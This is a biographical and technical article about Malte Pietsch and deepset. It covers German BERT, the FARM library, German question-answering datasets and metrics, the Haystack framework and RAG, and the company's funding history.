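# Malte Pietsch: from machine-learning engineer to co-founder and CTO of deepset

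## Education, early jobs and the founding of deepset

Malte Pietsch is a German machine-learning engineer and the chief technology officer (CTO) of deepset, a Berlin software company that he founded in June 2018 with Milos Rusic and Timo Möller. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse, search or produce human language. His career is of interest mostly because he was building language software for large companies, and publishing open-source tools for it, years before ChatGPT made the subject famous in November 2022. deepset now supplies the European Commission and other public bodies. In September 2026 Materna, an IT firm in Dortmund, announced a partnership with deepset aimed at the public sector and regulated industries.

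Most accounts of Pietsch's early years come from interviews with him and Rusic and from short conference speaker biographies. These sources are fairly reliable for employers and dates, but less so for how well the early projects went, since both founders were still selling the company's products when they spoke.

### What changed in late 2018

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. The models behind ChatGPT are transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer determines what each word in a passage means by weighing it against other words there.

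Google released BERT, a transformer, in late 2018. The training program hides some of the words in a sentence, and the network learns to predict them from the words on either side. Predicting the missing word in "the mechanic replaced the ___ on the left wing" requires some grammar and some knowledge of what aircraft have on their wings. Nobody has to label the text beforehand, because the hidden word is the right answer.

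A network that fills gaps is of little use to a business until someone fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task or subject area. Pietsch explained how this works to De Feo in *Deepset*, a podcast interview for Amazon Web Services (AWS) from about spring 2020, when the company was almost two years old. The engineer keeps BERT as the core and adds a few layers on top, known as a prediction head, which turn the core's output into a result such as a document category or the answer to a question. One core can serve several tasks with different heads. When a better language model comes out, the engineer can replace the core without rewriting the whole codebase.

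Before that, Pietsch said, a company with a language problem would look for a network architecture suited to that one problem and then have people annotate many examples. Few companies had enough annotated data, which he called the biggest problem in applying research in industry. They did have raw text, which is all that the first stage of BERT's training requires.

Reusing a finished model also takes far less computing than training one. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, took about a day to train on 1,024 of Nvidia's V100 graphics processors, according to *Deepset achieves a 3.9x speedup and 12.8x cost reduction*, an AWS post that Pietsch wrote with engineers from AWS and Nvidia. He told De Feo that fine-tuning an existing model to answer questions took perhaps an hour or two on a machine with four V100s. Fine-tuning therefore used several thousand times less computing, which made the method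 feasible for a very small company.

### Munich, Carnegie Mellon and plista

Pietsch holds a master's degree with honours from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and did research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to speaker biographies titled *Malte Pietsch* from PyData (2019) and Berlin Buzzwords (2023). Neither biography includes the subject of his degree, the topic of his research or any publication from it. Wellfound, a recruitment site for startups, lists him as "M.Sc at TUM & Carnegie Mellon", which could suggest a degree from both universities. This looks like an abbreviation of the same facts, since the fuller biographies separate the Munich degree from the American research.

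After university he worked as a data scientist for what both conference biographies call "multiple startups". One was plista, a Berlin advertising-technology company, where he worked from 2016 to 2018 according to *deepset*, a company profile on the job site Welcome to the Jungle. That profile is the only source for the dates, but they are consistent with deepset's founding in mid-2018. His first work in NLP also came before deepset, according to his biography for AI_dev Europe (2025), a developers' conference in Amsterdam.

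Pietsch has said little in public about these jobs, but he told De Feo that at an earlier startup, which he did not name, he had a habit he later regretted of rushing out whatever code he had. He then lost a lot of time to debugging and maintenance. He also described a model of his that failed in production without producing an error message. Its results slowly got worse because he and his colleagues had updated the components around a script deep inside the system but forgotten the script. Ordinary software usually crashes when something like this goes wrong, but a machine-learning model may go on giving plausible answers of declining quality. He concluded that even an early trial needs tests, cleanly separated components and some way of monitoring the results.

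### Three founders

Before deepset, Rusic was director of market development at Konux, a Munich firm that makes monitoring systems for railways, from 2016 to 2018, according to Welcome to the Jungle. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and at TU Munich, according to *Milos Rusic*, a biography for the R.AI.SE Summit, and he describes his background as mathematical. Möller, the third founder, later wrote several of the company's research papers with Pietsch.

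Rusic became chief executive and Pietsch CTO. *Deepset*, an April 2022 post by GV, a venture fund that had just invested in the company, gives them these titles, and deepset still lists them that way. Their roles were less distinct in practice, because for years the founders also did the selling.

Rusic described the founding idea on stage in Dailymotion's *Founder’s Story Scaling Against the Odds*, a conversation with one of deepset's investors that apparently took place in 2023. He said the founders spent a lot of time in 2016 and 2017 with an earlier generation of NLP models. They assumed that search engines, virtual assistants and office processes would come to rely on such models, but they didn't know how a model becomes a working part of a company's product or process, and they started deepset to find out.

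The company was already a few months old when BERT appeared, although deepset now tells the story of 2018 with BERT and the 2017 transformer paper as its starting point. Its founders had bet on language technology in general, and the particular technology that made that bet succeed arrived later. The transformer design was more than a year old when BERT came out, and OpenAI had already used it to train its first GPT model, so Rusic is not quite right to call BERT the first transformer. BERT was the model that convinced him the technology was ready for wide use.

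### Five thousand euros and paying clients

The fullest account of deepset's start is *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, the transcript of an interview Pietsch gave to the podcast Category Visionaries. The transcript is automatic and has errors ("NLP" appears once as "nap"), and the summary at the top calls Pietsch the CEO, which is Rusic's post. The transcript is undated, but the interview most likely took place in 2024, because Pietsch refers to the hectic year after ChatGPT as "last year" and says the company is more than six years old.

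Pietsch recalls that deepset began with about €5,000 in the bank. The founders wanted a product company from the outset and had a few ideas, but they did not want to risk everything on one of them at the start. They bootstrapped the company, funding its growth with revenue from custom machine-learning systems they built for large companies instead of outside investment. By 2019 the clients included Siemens, Airbus and the scientific publisher Springer Nature, according to PyData.

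Pietsch says the service business was "very profitable" and grew to "quite some revenue", but he gives no figures. The founders later chose to sell a product instead, although he thinks staying with services might have been easier financially.

Rusic remembers the same years as less comfortable. Hardly anyone at the client companies knew what NLP stood for, he says in the Dailymotion talk, so pitching the technology got nowhere and the founders had to start with a problem the client already had. They did the taxes and bookkeeping themselves, and he often found the lack of money for such things very frustrating. Both accounts can be true, because a consultancy of a few people can make a good profit on each project and still have nobody to do the paperwork.

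Rusic also thinks that having no investors helped the company. With venture money, he suspects, deepset would have spent more on marketing and other things that did not matter yet, when the only important question was what product to build. The team of about ten met every morning, so keeping everyone informed took no effort. Some of this may be hindsight, since he was sitting next to an investor who had admired this restraint. But his account is consistent with the dates, as deepset took no venture capital until 2021.

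### The Airbus project

The deepset team was in the middle of a project for Airbus when Google released BERT. Pietsch says in *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools* that the team quickly took up the new model, trained a first one of its own and tailored it to Airbus's subject matter. He believes this determined the company's direction from then on.

He wanted a tailored model because BERT had learned its English from Wikipedia and books. Most companies he knew used more specialized English, Pietsch told De Feo, and he gave law and aerospace as examples of fields with their own terminology. A model that has rarely encountered a term has little information for interpreting sentences that depend on it. Further training on the client's own documents supplies the missing examples. By the time Pietsch and his co-authors wrote the AWS post, deepset was regularly training models for finance and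 aerospace, for languages that existing models did not cover, and for the jargon of individual clients.

Pietsch does not say what task the Airbus model performed, how much text it learned from or whether Airbus put it into daily use. The transcript is garbled at the point that would show whether the team trained a network from scratch or trained Google's finished model further. The second is more likely for a company of that size, given the cost of training from scratch. Rusic thinks deepset was probably among the first teams outside the big technology companies to use transformers in real products. That is plausible for a team that started within months of BERT's release, but it is a founder's estimate and he offers no comparison.

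### What the clients taught him

In *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools*, Pietsch's main advice to people starting an AI company was "Be close to your customers." He said the service years were incredibly valuable because the team saw the problems of many different companies before it had a product. He thinks technically minded founders are particularly at risk of building towards a vision for too long, then discovering that only the two or three customers they had talked to had that problem, while the other 200 needed something else. He would take on client work even if it didn't quite fit the product the founders had in mind.

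Pietsch says the founders were sure from the first day that people would one day talk to machines and operate a car's controls by voice. They were much less sure when, and at times they thought it might take longer than they had expected. They were encouraged that companies already paid for the modest things NLP could do.

His remarks to De Feo in 2020 are more useful on what went wrong at clients, because he made them close to the events and talked about engineering. Companies liked to begin with a proof of concept, a quick trial to see whether an idea works, and the quickest way to build one was to use the scripts that researchers had published with a paper. The trial would succeed, but when someone asked how to put it into production, the company would find that the code could not handle its volume of documents, or that rewriting it would take six months or a year. Many projects ended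 at that point. Pietsch said that 16 percent of trials reach production, but he was quoting from memory and gave no source, so the figure is unreliable. The pattern he describes is specific, though, and he had seen it with many customers. His remedy, which he had learned in his earlier job, was to write the trial itself as maintainable software.

Pietsch regrets that the founders didn't hire a professional salesperson sooner. They did all the selling themselves until they hired one, apparently in October 2023, and by then they were getting more enquiries than they could answer quickly. He also told De Feo that he regrets coming late to open source. It took him quite a while to contribute to other people's projects and longer still to publish his own, and he didn't see how many users and job applicants a free model could bring in until deepset released a German version of BERT.

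## German BERT and the question-answering research, 2019 to 2021

German BERT, the free model that changed Pietsch's mind about open source, came out on 14 June 2019. Its four authors, all from deepset, were Branden Chan, Timo Möller, Pietsch and Tanay Soni. Over the next two years, Pietsch and his colleagues also published a software library for fine-tuning, several question-answering data sets and a new way of scoring answers. He is the last-named author of three research papers from 2020 and 2021. None of these publications describes his own part in the work.

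### Why a German model

Google already offered a multilingual BERT that covered 104 languages, including German, but it had two drawbacks for a German company. BERT splits rare words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. When 104 languages share that vocabulary, few of the pieces suit German, so a long compound noun breaks into many short fragments that mean little on their own. The shared vocabulary also makes the model bigger. *German's Next Language Model* (Chan, Schweter and Möller, 2020) lists multilingual BERT at 172 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and German BERT at 110 million. The extra parameters take up memory without benefiting a company that works only in German.

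The team collected about 12 GB of German text, according to *German BERT* (2019), deepset's description of the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Wikipedia supplied 6 GB, news articles 3.6 GB and court decisions 2.4 GB. Training ran for 810,000 steps on passages of up to 128 word pieces, with 1,024 passages in each step, and then for 30,000 steps on passages of up to 512. The computation needed to compare every word with every other rises with the square of the passage length, so training mostly on short passages and leaving the long ones to the end saves computing time.

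Training German BERT took about nine days on a single cloud TPU v2, a Google processor for neural networks that customers rent by the hour. A company without investors could afford this, but could not have afforded to train RoBERTa.

### How good it was

The team tested the model on five tasks. Two used tweets from GermEval 2018, a German research competition. One was to separate offensive tweets from the rest, and the other was to sort the tweets into four classes. Two more, GermEval 2014 and CoNLL 2003, involved finding the names of people, organisations and places. The fifth was sorting news articles by topic.

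In their 2020 paper, Chan and colleagues compared German BERT with multilingual BERT and several newer models on three of these tasks. The scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels it finds) on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Tweets, 2 classes | Tweets, 4 classes | Names | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
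| Multilingual BERT | 172m | 70.00 | 45.20 | 87.44 | 67.55 |
| deepset's German BERT | 110m | 74.70 | 48.80 | 86.87 | 70.12 |
| Bavarian State Library's German BERT | 110m | 75.23 | 47.39 | 87.90 | 70.17 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 550m | 78.38 | 54.10 | 87.07 | 73.18 |
| GBERT base | 110m | 78.17 | 50.90 | 87.98 | 72.35 |
| GELECTRA large | 335m | 80.70 | 55.16 | 88.95 | 74.94 |

German BERT's lead over the multilingual model came entirely from the tweets, and on names it was slightly behind. The German models also did better in an outside test, *Re-Evaluating GermEval17 Using German Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021). On one task, deepset's model scored 0.756, the comparable multilingual BERT 0.706, and a model from the Bavarian State Library 0.761.

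The team ran the five tasks on seven snapshots of the model, from step 0 to step 840,000, and was most surprised that performance came close to its maximum early in the run. Even a network with random starting values, with no training on the 12 GB, did well at detecting offensive tweets after training on 795 kB of labelled examples. Either the model learned little in the later days of training, or the tasks were too easy to show what it had learned. The random network's result points to the second explanation, at least for the tweets.

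German BERT's lead over multilingual models did not last long. In November 2019, Facebook released XLM-RoBERTa, which covers 100 languages and was trained on 2.5 terabytes of web text. Chan reported in *XLM-RoBERTa* that the model beat deepset's German model on German tasks, and advised German developers to consider it. But it was five times as large, so German BERT still took less compute to run.

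deepset's answer was GBERT and GELECTRA, which it built with the Bavarian State Library in 2020. Pietsch is not an author of that paper. Chan and colleagues thank him and Soni for "regular sparring" and for maintaining the software they used in their tests. The new models learned from up to 163 GB of text, most of it from the web. GBERT's training hides whole words instead of single pieces, which makes the guessing harder and the training more useful. GELECTRA learns by spotting words that a second network has swapped for plausible alternatives, so it gets feedback on every word and not only on the hidden ones. The authors chose the best snapshot of each new model by its results on these same three tasks, which tilts the table somewhat in their favour.

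### FARM

On 17 July 2019, a month after German BERT, deepset created the public code repository for FARM (Framework for Adapting Representation Models), according to the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms. FARM implemented the design Pietsch described to De Feo, with interchangeable prediction heads on top of a language model.

The heads are separate because tasks need different outputs. A head that finds names must label every word, while one that classifies documents gives a single label for the whole text. Training two heads together can also be useful. deepset's own description of its *FARM* library gives the example of documents with tags such as the author's name. If the tags hint at a document's class, training a second head to predict them can help the model classify the documents.

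FARM was also Pietsch's response to the failed trials he had seen at clients, because developers could build a quick trial with it and use the same code in production. By deepset's own measurement, a redesign in late 2019 cut the time to prepare a standard question-answering data set from about 20 minutes to 42 seconds.

Pietsch's part in FARM is easier to trace than his part in the papers. His Hugging Face user name is "tholor", and FARM's release notes, collected on Ecosyste.ms, list that name among the five contributors to the first version. The same account published several later versions. One of these, from 2020, has notes on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. According to the notes, RAG suits most companies better than GPT-3 because it draws on a company's own documents. The notes appeared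 two years before ChatGPT. Pietsch may not have written them, even though his account published the release.

deepset stopped developing FARM in November 2021 and moved its main features into Haystack, its framework for search and question answering.

### Marking an answer and scoring it

Most of the research concerned extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of a given text. The prediction head scores each word piece as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and the program picks the best pair. Because the model only selects existing text, it cannot combine facts from two distant sentences or put an answer in its own words. It also cannot invent a sentence, and a reader can check the answer in its original context.

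Researchers usually train and test these models on data in the format of SQuAD, an English collection from Stanford in which people wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and marked the answers. They then compare the model's span with the human one. Suppose the question is when deepset began, the annotator marked "Juni 2018", and the model marks "im Juni 2018" ("in June 2018"). Exact match allows no difference at all, so the score is 0. F1 counts shared words:

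- Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the annotator's answer, here 2/3.
- Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the model found, here 2/2 = 1.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 2/3 × 1 / (5/3) = 0.8.

Some versions of F1 drop common words such as "im" before counting, which would raise the score to 1. A third measure, top-1 accuracy, counts an answer as correct if the model's span overlaps the annotator's at all.

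### COVID-QA

*COVID-QA* (Möller, Reina and colleagues, 2020), the first of Pietsch's three papers, applied this method to the pandemic. It presented 2,019 question-answer pairs on 147 scientific articles, mostly about COVID-19. Anthony Reina, a medical doctor at Intel, led 15 volunteers, all with at least a master's degree in biomedical science, and checked every pair himself.

The team took a RoBERTa model already trained to answer questions on SQuAD and trained it further on the new data. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Exact match rose from 21.84 to 25.90 percent and F1 from 49.43 to 59.53.

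The gain in F1 is large for so few examples, and it supports Pietsch's view that specialist fields need their own training data. The final scores are still poor, as the model finds the exact answer only a quarter of the time, which is too unreliable for a doctor in a hurry. The articles averaged about 6,100 word pieces, against 153 for a SQuAD passage, and the answers were four times as long as SQuAD's. Möller and colleagues also had only one marked answer per question, so they could not tell how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

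### GermanQuAD and GermanDPR

There was no large hand-made German equivalent of SQuAD, so deepset made one. *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR* (Möller, Risch and Pietsch, 2021) describes 13,722 questions on passages from German Wikipedia, 11,518 for training and 2,204 for testing. Most of the annotators were students, who first attended a two-hour workshop. An expert checked the first 300 questions from each of them. They were told to avoid the passage's wording and to write questions that make sense on their own. For example, "When did Israel join the OECD?" is acceptable, but "What year did Albert die?" is not, because a search engine could not determine which Albert is meant.

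Each test question has up to three answers from different people, which allows a comparison with human performance. The main results, in percent, were these:

| Model | Question-answering data | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA base (110m) | SQuAD in machine translation | 47.2 | 65.9 |
| GELECTRA base (110m) | the same, then GermanQuAD | 58.7 | 78.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base (270m) | English SQuAD | 49.1 | 68.6 |
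| XLM-RoBERTa base (270m) | the same, then GermanQuAD | 59.3 | 78.1 |
| GELECTRA large (335m) | SQuAD in machine translation | 58.5 | 78.8 |
| GELECTRA large (335m) | the same, then GermanQuAD | 68.6 | 88.1 |
| Human | none | 66.4 | 89.5 |

The small German model performed poorly when trained on machine-translated questions. The multilingual model did better on German questions after training only on English ones. Training on GermanQuAD raised exact-match scores by about ten points in every case. The small German model and the multilingual one then scored almost the same, so the German model's advantage was that it was less than half the size.

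People matched one another's answers exactly only two times in three, mostly because they disagreed about where an answer begins and ends. Such disagreement also explains the small model's results on XQuAD, a data set from another team. After training on GermanQuAD, the model's exact match on XQuAD fell from 59.2 to 45.6 percent, while its top-1 accuracy rose from 82.9 to 85.0 percent. It found the right place more often but marked longer answers than XQuAD's annotators had.

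A question-answering model finds answers in a passage of text, but a company may have millions of passages, so a separate program called a retriever first picks out a few. The usual method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It can miss a passage containing "physicians" when the question contains "doctors".

Dense passage retrieval, which Facebook researchers and others published in 2020, compares meanings instead. One BERT model turns the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a second does the same for each passage. The program multiplies the question's list by each passage's list, entry by entry, adds up the products, and returns the passages with the highest totals. It can compute the passage vectors in advance, so it only has to process the question when a user types it.

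Training raises the score for the right passage and lowers it for wrong ones. Most wrong passages are already in the training batch. In a batch of 40 questions, each question can use the right passages for the other 39 as wrong ones. These are usually too easy to rule out, so Möller and colleagues also used BM25 to find passages that resemble the question but do not contain the answer. The resulting data set, GermanDPR, has 9,275 training pairs and 1,025 test pairs, each with one right passage and three of these misleading ones.

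In a search through 2.8 million passages covering all of German Wikipedia, the new retriever ranked the right passage in its top ten for 60.98 percent of questions, compared with 46.54 percent for BM25. Pietsch and his co-authors knew of no earlier dense retriever of this kind for a language other than English. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the annotators deliberately avoided the words of the passage, which handicaps BM25's search for shared words. BM25 does well when people know the exact term or part number, as employees searching their own company's files often do.

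### Semantic Answer Similarity

The third paper came out of a problem with scoring. If the annotator marked "24" and the model marks "vierundzwanzig", German for 24, the two answers share no words, so exact match and F1 are both 0, just as they would be for a wrong answer. Top-1 accuracy does not help if the two forms are in different sentences.

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, use a transformer to score answers. Their metric, SAS, joins the two answers into one input with a separator between them, and a model trained on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings gives the pair a score. Because the model processes both answers together, it can give "24" and "vierundzwanzig" a high score if it has learned in training that they mean the same, which a word count cannot do. In the paper's example, the question is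 how many plant species the Amazon region has. The annotator marked "40,000" and the question-answering model marked "tens of thousands", which scores 0 on all three older measures. SAS gives 0.55, close to the human rating of 0.50.

To test the metric, the researchers rated 942 pairs of answers in English and 425 in German, and added 3,658 English pairs with ratings from another project. They calculated how closely each metric followed the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For German pairs with no word in common, SAS reached 0.49 and F1 was 0 by definition, while the agreement between two human raters was 0.64. Where the answers shared some words, SAS reached 0.68 and F1 reached 0.55.

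These results support using SAS alongside the older scores, but not relying on it to judge a single answer. Only 137 of the German pairs had no word in common, and the correlation on the comparable pairs from the other project was only 0.31. The German version was also trained on machine-translated ratings, and machine translation had given disappointing results in GermanQuAD. A follow-up, *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022), found that SAS performs worse on some types of data than on others.

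### What is still in use

Newer German models have long since overtaken German BERT. *GottBERT* (Scheible, Frei and colleagues, 2020) presented one a year after German BERT, and *GeistBERT* (2025) builds on that model. *TabiBERT* (2025) describes another family, ModernGBERT, with up to a billion parameters. More significantly, general language models now routinely handle German. *NER-D* (November 2026), a test of how well models find names in German text, leaves out German-only models because they are outdated compared with multilingual ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

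Small German models are still used for narrow tasks with a few thousand labelled examples. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), on German climate news, still calls single-language models the preferred choice for classifying text in one language and cites GBERT and GELECTRA. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) fine-tunes both as baselines. Pietsch was not an author of these two successors to German BERT. Dang and Chen (2025) built a search model for RAG around German BERT itself, described in *A Model and Package for German ColBERT*.

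Pietsch's data sets have stayed useful longer than the models they were made for, because questions with known answers can test any new system. *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (September 2026) uses GermanQuAD and GermanDPR as two of its six German search tests. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, cites the paper that introduced both data sets.

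## Haystack and the three funding rounds

Haystack is the open-source Python framework that deepset built after FARM, and the company's commercial product runs on it. FARM could train a model to find an answer in a text, but clients wanted answers from thousands of texts at once. Chan (2019), in *Modern Question Answering Systems Explained*, reported that FARM had real difficulty handling large numbers of long documents.

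Rusic recalls a customer demo in which queries took about a minute. Such delays are expected when a transformer has to process every passage again for each question. If it processes 100 passages a second, 6,000 passages take a minute and a million take almost three hours.

As deepset's *Question Answering at Scale With Haystack* explains, Haystack first uses a retriever that needs little compute to discard documents that have no chance of being relevant. A more compute-intensive model, which deepset called the reader, then searches the few remaining documents for the answer.

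### When it came out and who wrote it

Published dates for Haystack's release range from November 2019 to 2020. The code repository was created on 14 November 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the project's citation file lists the same day as the release date. deepset's *Releases* list dates the "Initial Release" to 28 November, the day Chan announced the framework. Balderton, the venture firm that later invested in deepset, puts the launch in December, which is probably off by only a few days.

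Haystack became public in November 2019. The 2020 date refers to a later version, which deepset published on 5 May 2020 after testing it in its first production deployments. The company called this version its "first proper release" and considered it ready for regular use. SiliconANGLE's *Deepset, creator of the open-source NLP framework Haystack, raises $14M* (2022) must be referring to this version, since it puts the first release less than two years before April 2022.

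The citation file in Ecosyste.ms' *farm-haystack* lists twelve authors, with Pietsch first and Möller second. The same page lists 4,102 commits, or saved changes to the code, from 286 people. Pietsch made 252, the sixth most. Commits vary widely in size, so this is a rough measure, but it shows that he wrote a good deal of Haystack himself while he was CTO.

### One question through a pipeline

Haystack calls a chain of connected components a pipeline. Suppose an insurance company has 5,000 policy documents, and a clerk wants to know how long a customer has to report water damage. Most of the work happens before the clerk asks:

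1. A converter turns PDF and Word files into plain text. It can also remove the headers and footers that repeat on every page.
2. A splitter cuts the text into passages. Models can only read a limited amount at once, and a single vector for a whole contract would blur its many subjects together.
3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector.
4. A document store keeps the passages and vectors, along with details such as the file name and page number. For production systems deepset recommended Elasticsearch, a widely used search database.

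Then the question comes in:

5. The retriever turns the question into a vector too and fetches, say, the ten passages whose vectors fit it best. It can also match words with BM25.
6. A ranker can reorder the ten by comparing each one with the question more carefully. This is too slow for the whole collection but affordable for ten passages.
7. A model answers the question from the best passages.

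A developer can swap any of these parts for another. If the answers are poor, the developer first needs to know whether the retriever missed the right passage or the model misread it. From July 2020, developers could use Haystack to test the two separately.

### From marking answers to writing them

The last step has changed the most since 2019. In the early versions, an extractive reader marked the best span in each passage and scored it by adding the scores for its start and end. Haystack then chose the span with the highest total, so it would pick one that scored 5 + 4 = 9 over one from another passage that scored 2 + 1 = 3.

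Many programs would convert the scores in each passage into probabilities that add up to 1. The second span might then get a probability of 95 percent only because everything else in its passage was worse. Chan explains that deepset skipped this conversion to keep scores from different passages comparable. The reader could also label a passage as containing no answer, and if it labeled every passage this way, the clerk got no answer.

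With RAG, a large language model writes the answer instead. Haystack fills a template with an instruction, the retrieved passages and the question, and sends the result to the model. The model can combine a 14-day deadline from one passage with an exception for customers abroad from another, which an extractive reader cannot do. It can also make claims that none of the passages supports.

An agent is a program that goes further, with a language model choosing the next step and calling tools until a task is done. If the clerk asks whether a customer reported the damage in time, an agent might search the policies for the deadline, look up two dates in the claims database and compare them. If the first search finds nothing useful, the agent can try another.

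Haystack's original design made such programs awkward to build. Every pipeline had to begin with a query or a file, even if the developer needed neither, and data could only flow forwards. deepset's *Introducing Haystack 2.0-Beta and Advent of Haystack* compares this to going down a water slide. The company rewrote the framework and released a beta in December 2023. The stable version followed on 11 March 2024, according to noze's *Haystack*.

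In version 2.0, each component declares what kind of data it takes and returns, so Haystack can reject a connection between incompatible components while the developer is still building the pipeline. Pipelines can also loop, and one of the first things the team tried was a component that sends an answer back for another attempt if it isn't good enough. Later versions let a developer pause an agent mid-task and inspect what it is doing, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of farm-haystack*.

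The rewrite required existing users to migrate their pipelines to a new package. It seems that most did, or that new users replaced them. Ecosyste.ms recorded about 396,000 downloads of the new package in one month of 2025, while an earlier count for the old one was about 78,000. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people use it.

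### Pietsch's case for retrieval, and where it fails

Pietsch argued for RAG at a Berlin conference on 20 June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. The abstract of his talk, Berlin Buzzwords' *Connect GPT with your data* (2023), lists four problems that companies have with large language models:

- The models know nothing about the company's own data.
- Their knowledge is out of date.
- They make things up, and it is hard to tell what sources an answer rests on.
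- Their performance is hard to assess.

Retrieval is a good answer to the first two. A model's training ends on a certain date, but a company can add a new policy to the document store and get answers from it the same day, without any training. Retrieval helps with the third because the program can show the passages it gave the model. It does not help much with the fourth, and it adds a retriever that also needs testing. For the fourth, Pietsch suggested collecting feedback from the system's users.

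The argument depends on the right passage reaching the model, which often doesn't happen. *Why Chatbots Still Fail* (2025), the abstract of another speaker's Berlin Buzzwords talk, says that many RAG chatbots fail at the simplest questions and are worse than plain ChatGPT, largely because of how developers split documents. In the insurance example, the splitter might put the 14-day deadline in one passage and the exception for customers abroad in the next. If the retriever finds only the first, the model will give some customers the wrong deadline. An old policy left in the store causes similar errors.

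Even when a language model is given the right passages, it can add claims that the passages don't support. In 2024 deepset added a component to Haystack that measures how much of an answer is supported. It uses a language model to split the answer into statements and check which ones follow from the retrieved documents. If three out of four do, the answer scores 0.75. The same release included SAS, the answer-scoring metric that Pietsch had helped develop in 2021.

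A perfect score only means that the answer matches the documents. The documents may be wrong or incomplete, and the model that checks the answer can make mistakes. RAG reduces invented and outdated answers, as Pietsch said, but a company still has to maintain its documents and test the results.

Rusic said on the podcast *Open Source Data* that, as a technical person, he had thought it was enough to list the retrieved documents under an answer, but users still didn't trust it. Ideally, he said, each fact would have a footnote leading to the exact passage, because nobody wants to search a document of several hundred pages to check a claim.

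### Choosing a product over services

Giving up profitable client projects for a product was a risk, because a product company spends money for years before it knows whether anyone will buy. In *Building the Next Generation of AI Tools* Pietsch says the founders wanted to see their technology running in other people's applications all over the world, and to leave some kind of legacy. He doesn't remember it as a hard decision, but they had to make it deliberately.

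Rusic describes the service years as research into what the solutions for different clients had in common. Haystack packaged those common parts.

Pietsch says deepset thought about a commercial product almost from the day it launched Haystack, whereas many open-source companies build a large community first and look for a way to earn money later. The founders asked for advice from people at Elastic, NGINX and Databricks, which had all built businesses on open-source software. They then tried several commercial prototypes alongside Haystack and waited until one seemed to have a market.

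His model for the result is Databricks, whose founders created Spark, a free engine for processing large amounts of data. Databricks sells a platform that runs Spark and handles much of the work around it. Similarly, developers can use Haystack for free, and deepset sells a platform built on it. The company launched this platform as deepset Cloud and has since renamed it twice, most recently to the Haystack Enterprise Platform.

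deepset had at first expected the framework to be enough. Rusic says the team thought that once developers had all the components in one place, they would simply start building. They did build, but then they couldn't tell whether the result was good enough to release. He had worked on forecasting before, where a developer can check a model's predictions against what actually happened. There is no such check for a summary of a risk report, because people disagree about what a good summary is. The platform was supposed to fill this gap with tools for comparing versions, collecting feedback and monitoring a system in use.

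Pietsch calls deepset's sales approach a "sandwich motion", which requires the approval of both managers and developers. The buyers are usually managers with a problem to solve, and most of them have never used Haystack. They ask their developers whether the technology is good. Developers rarely have a budget for it, but many have already tried Haystack and liked it, so they recommend the paid version.

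Releasing software as open source is a sensible way for a little-known company to gain trust, and Haystack did attract well-known users. Pietsch names Netflix as an early adopter and contributor, and deepset's *Haystack v1.0 Official Release* lists Airbus, Alcatel-Lucent and Etalab, a French government data agency. The weakness is that the licence lets a company with good developers run Haystack itself and never pay. deepset has not published how many Haystack users become customers.

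ArnoldIT's blog post *Following the Trail of DR LINK* (2022) raised a different doubt the day after deepset announced its 2022 funding round. It compares deepset with earlier sellers of enterprise search, who promised software that any firm could install and use to find answers. It suggests that deepset, too, would end up relying on customisation and services for revenue.

The post was too gloomy about the product, which deepset still sells more than four years later. But it had a point about services, because companies' documents and problems differ and somebody has to adapt the software to them. deepset still offers engineering services alongside the platform, according to a 2026 company profile by AI Engineer, a conference organiser. Without a breakdown of deepset's revenue, it is unclear how far the company has moved away from its old business.

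### The three rounds

deepset has raised $45.6 million from investors, which Balderton rounds up to $46 million. Almost two thirds of it came in the last round.

| Round | Date | Amount | Led by | Other funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | 8 March 2021 | $1.6m | System.One and Lunar Ventures | – |
| Series A | 28 April 2022 | $14m | GV | Harpoon Ventures, Acequia Capital, System.One, Lunar Ventures |
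| Series B | 9 August 2023 | $30m | Balderton Capital | GV, Harpoon Ventures, System.One, Lunar Ventures |

The pre-seed round came ten months after Haystack's first proper release, when deepset had gone almost three years without outside investors. The round was small and apparently funded the company while it was still experimenting with commercial products.

deepset raised the Series A to build the platform. It launched deepset Cloud the same day, in beta according to SiliconANGLE. Pietsch later dated the launch to around the start of 2023, possibly counting from the end of the beta. The round was the first German investment by GV, the venture arm of Google's parent company. Founders of several software companies also invested, including Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and a founder of NGINX, one of the companies whose people had advised deepset.

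ChatGPT came out seven months later. Pietsch says the speed of the market's reaction surprised him more than the breakthrough. New competitors, open-source projects and customers appeared overnight. One of his co-founders compared the next year to being inside a washing machine.

The 2023 round came in the middle of this. deepset's *Announcing Our New Funding Round Led by Balderton Capital* (2023) says that the company had doubled to 50 people within a year. It planned to spend the money on better ways to test each part of a RAG pipeline, on monitoring, and on versions for customers with strict privacy requirements, who could run the platform in their own closed-off section of a cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Deepset nabs $30M to speed up natural language processing projects* (2023) adds that the company planned to expand internationally and hire 20 to 25 people by the end of the year. Rusic said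 on *Open Source Data* that a big part of the investment would go into bringing the product to market.

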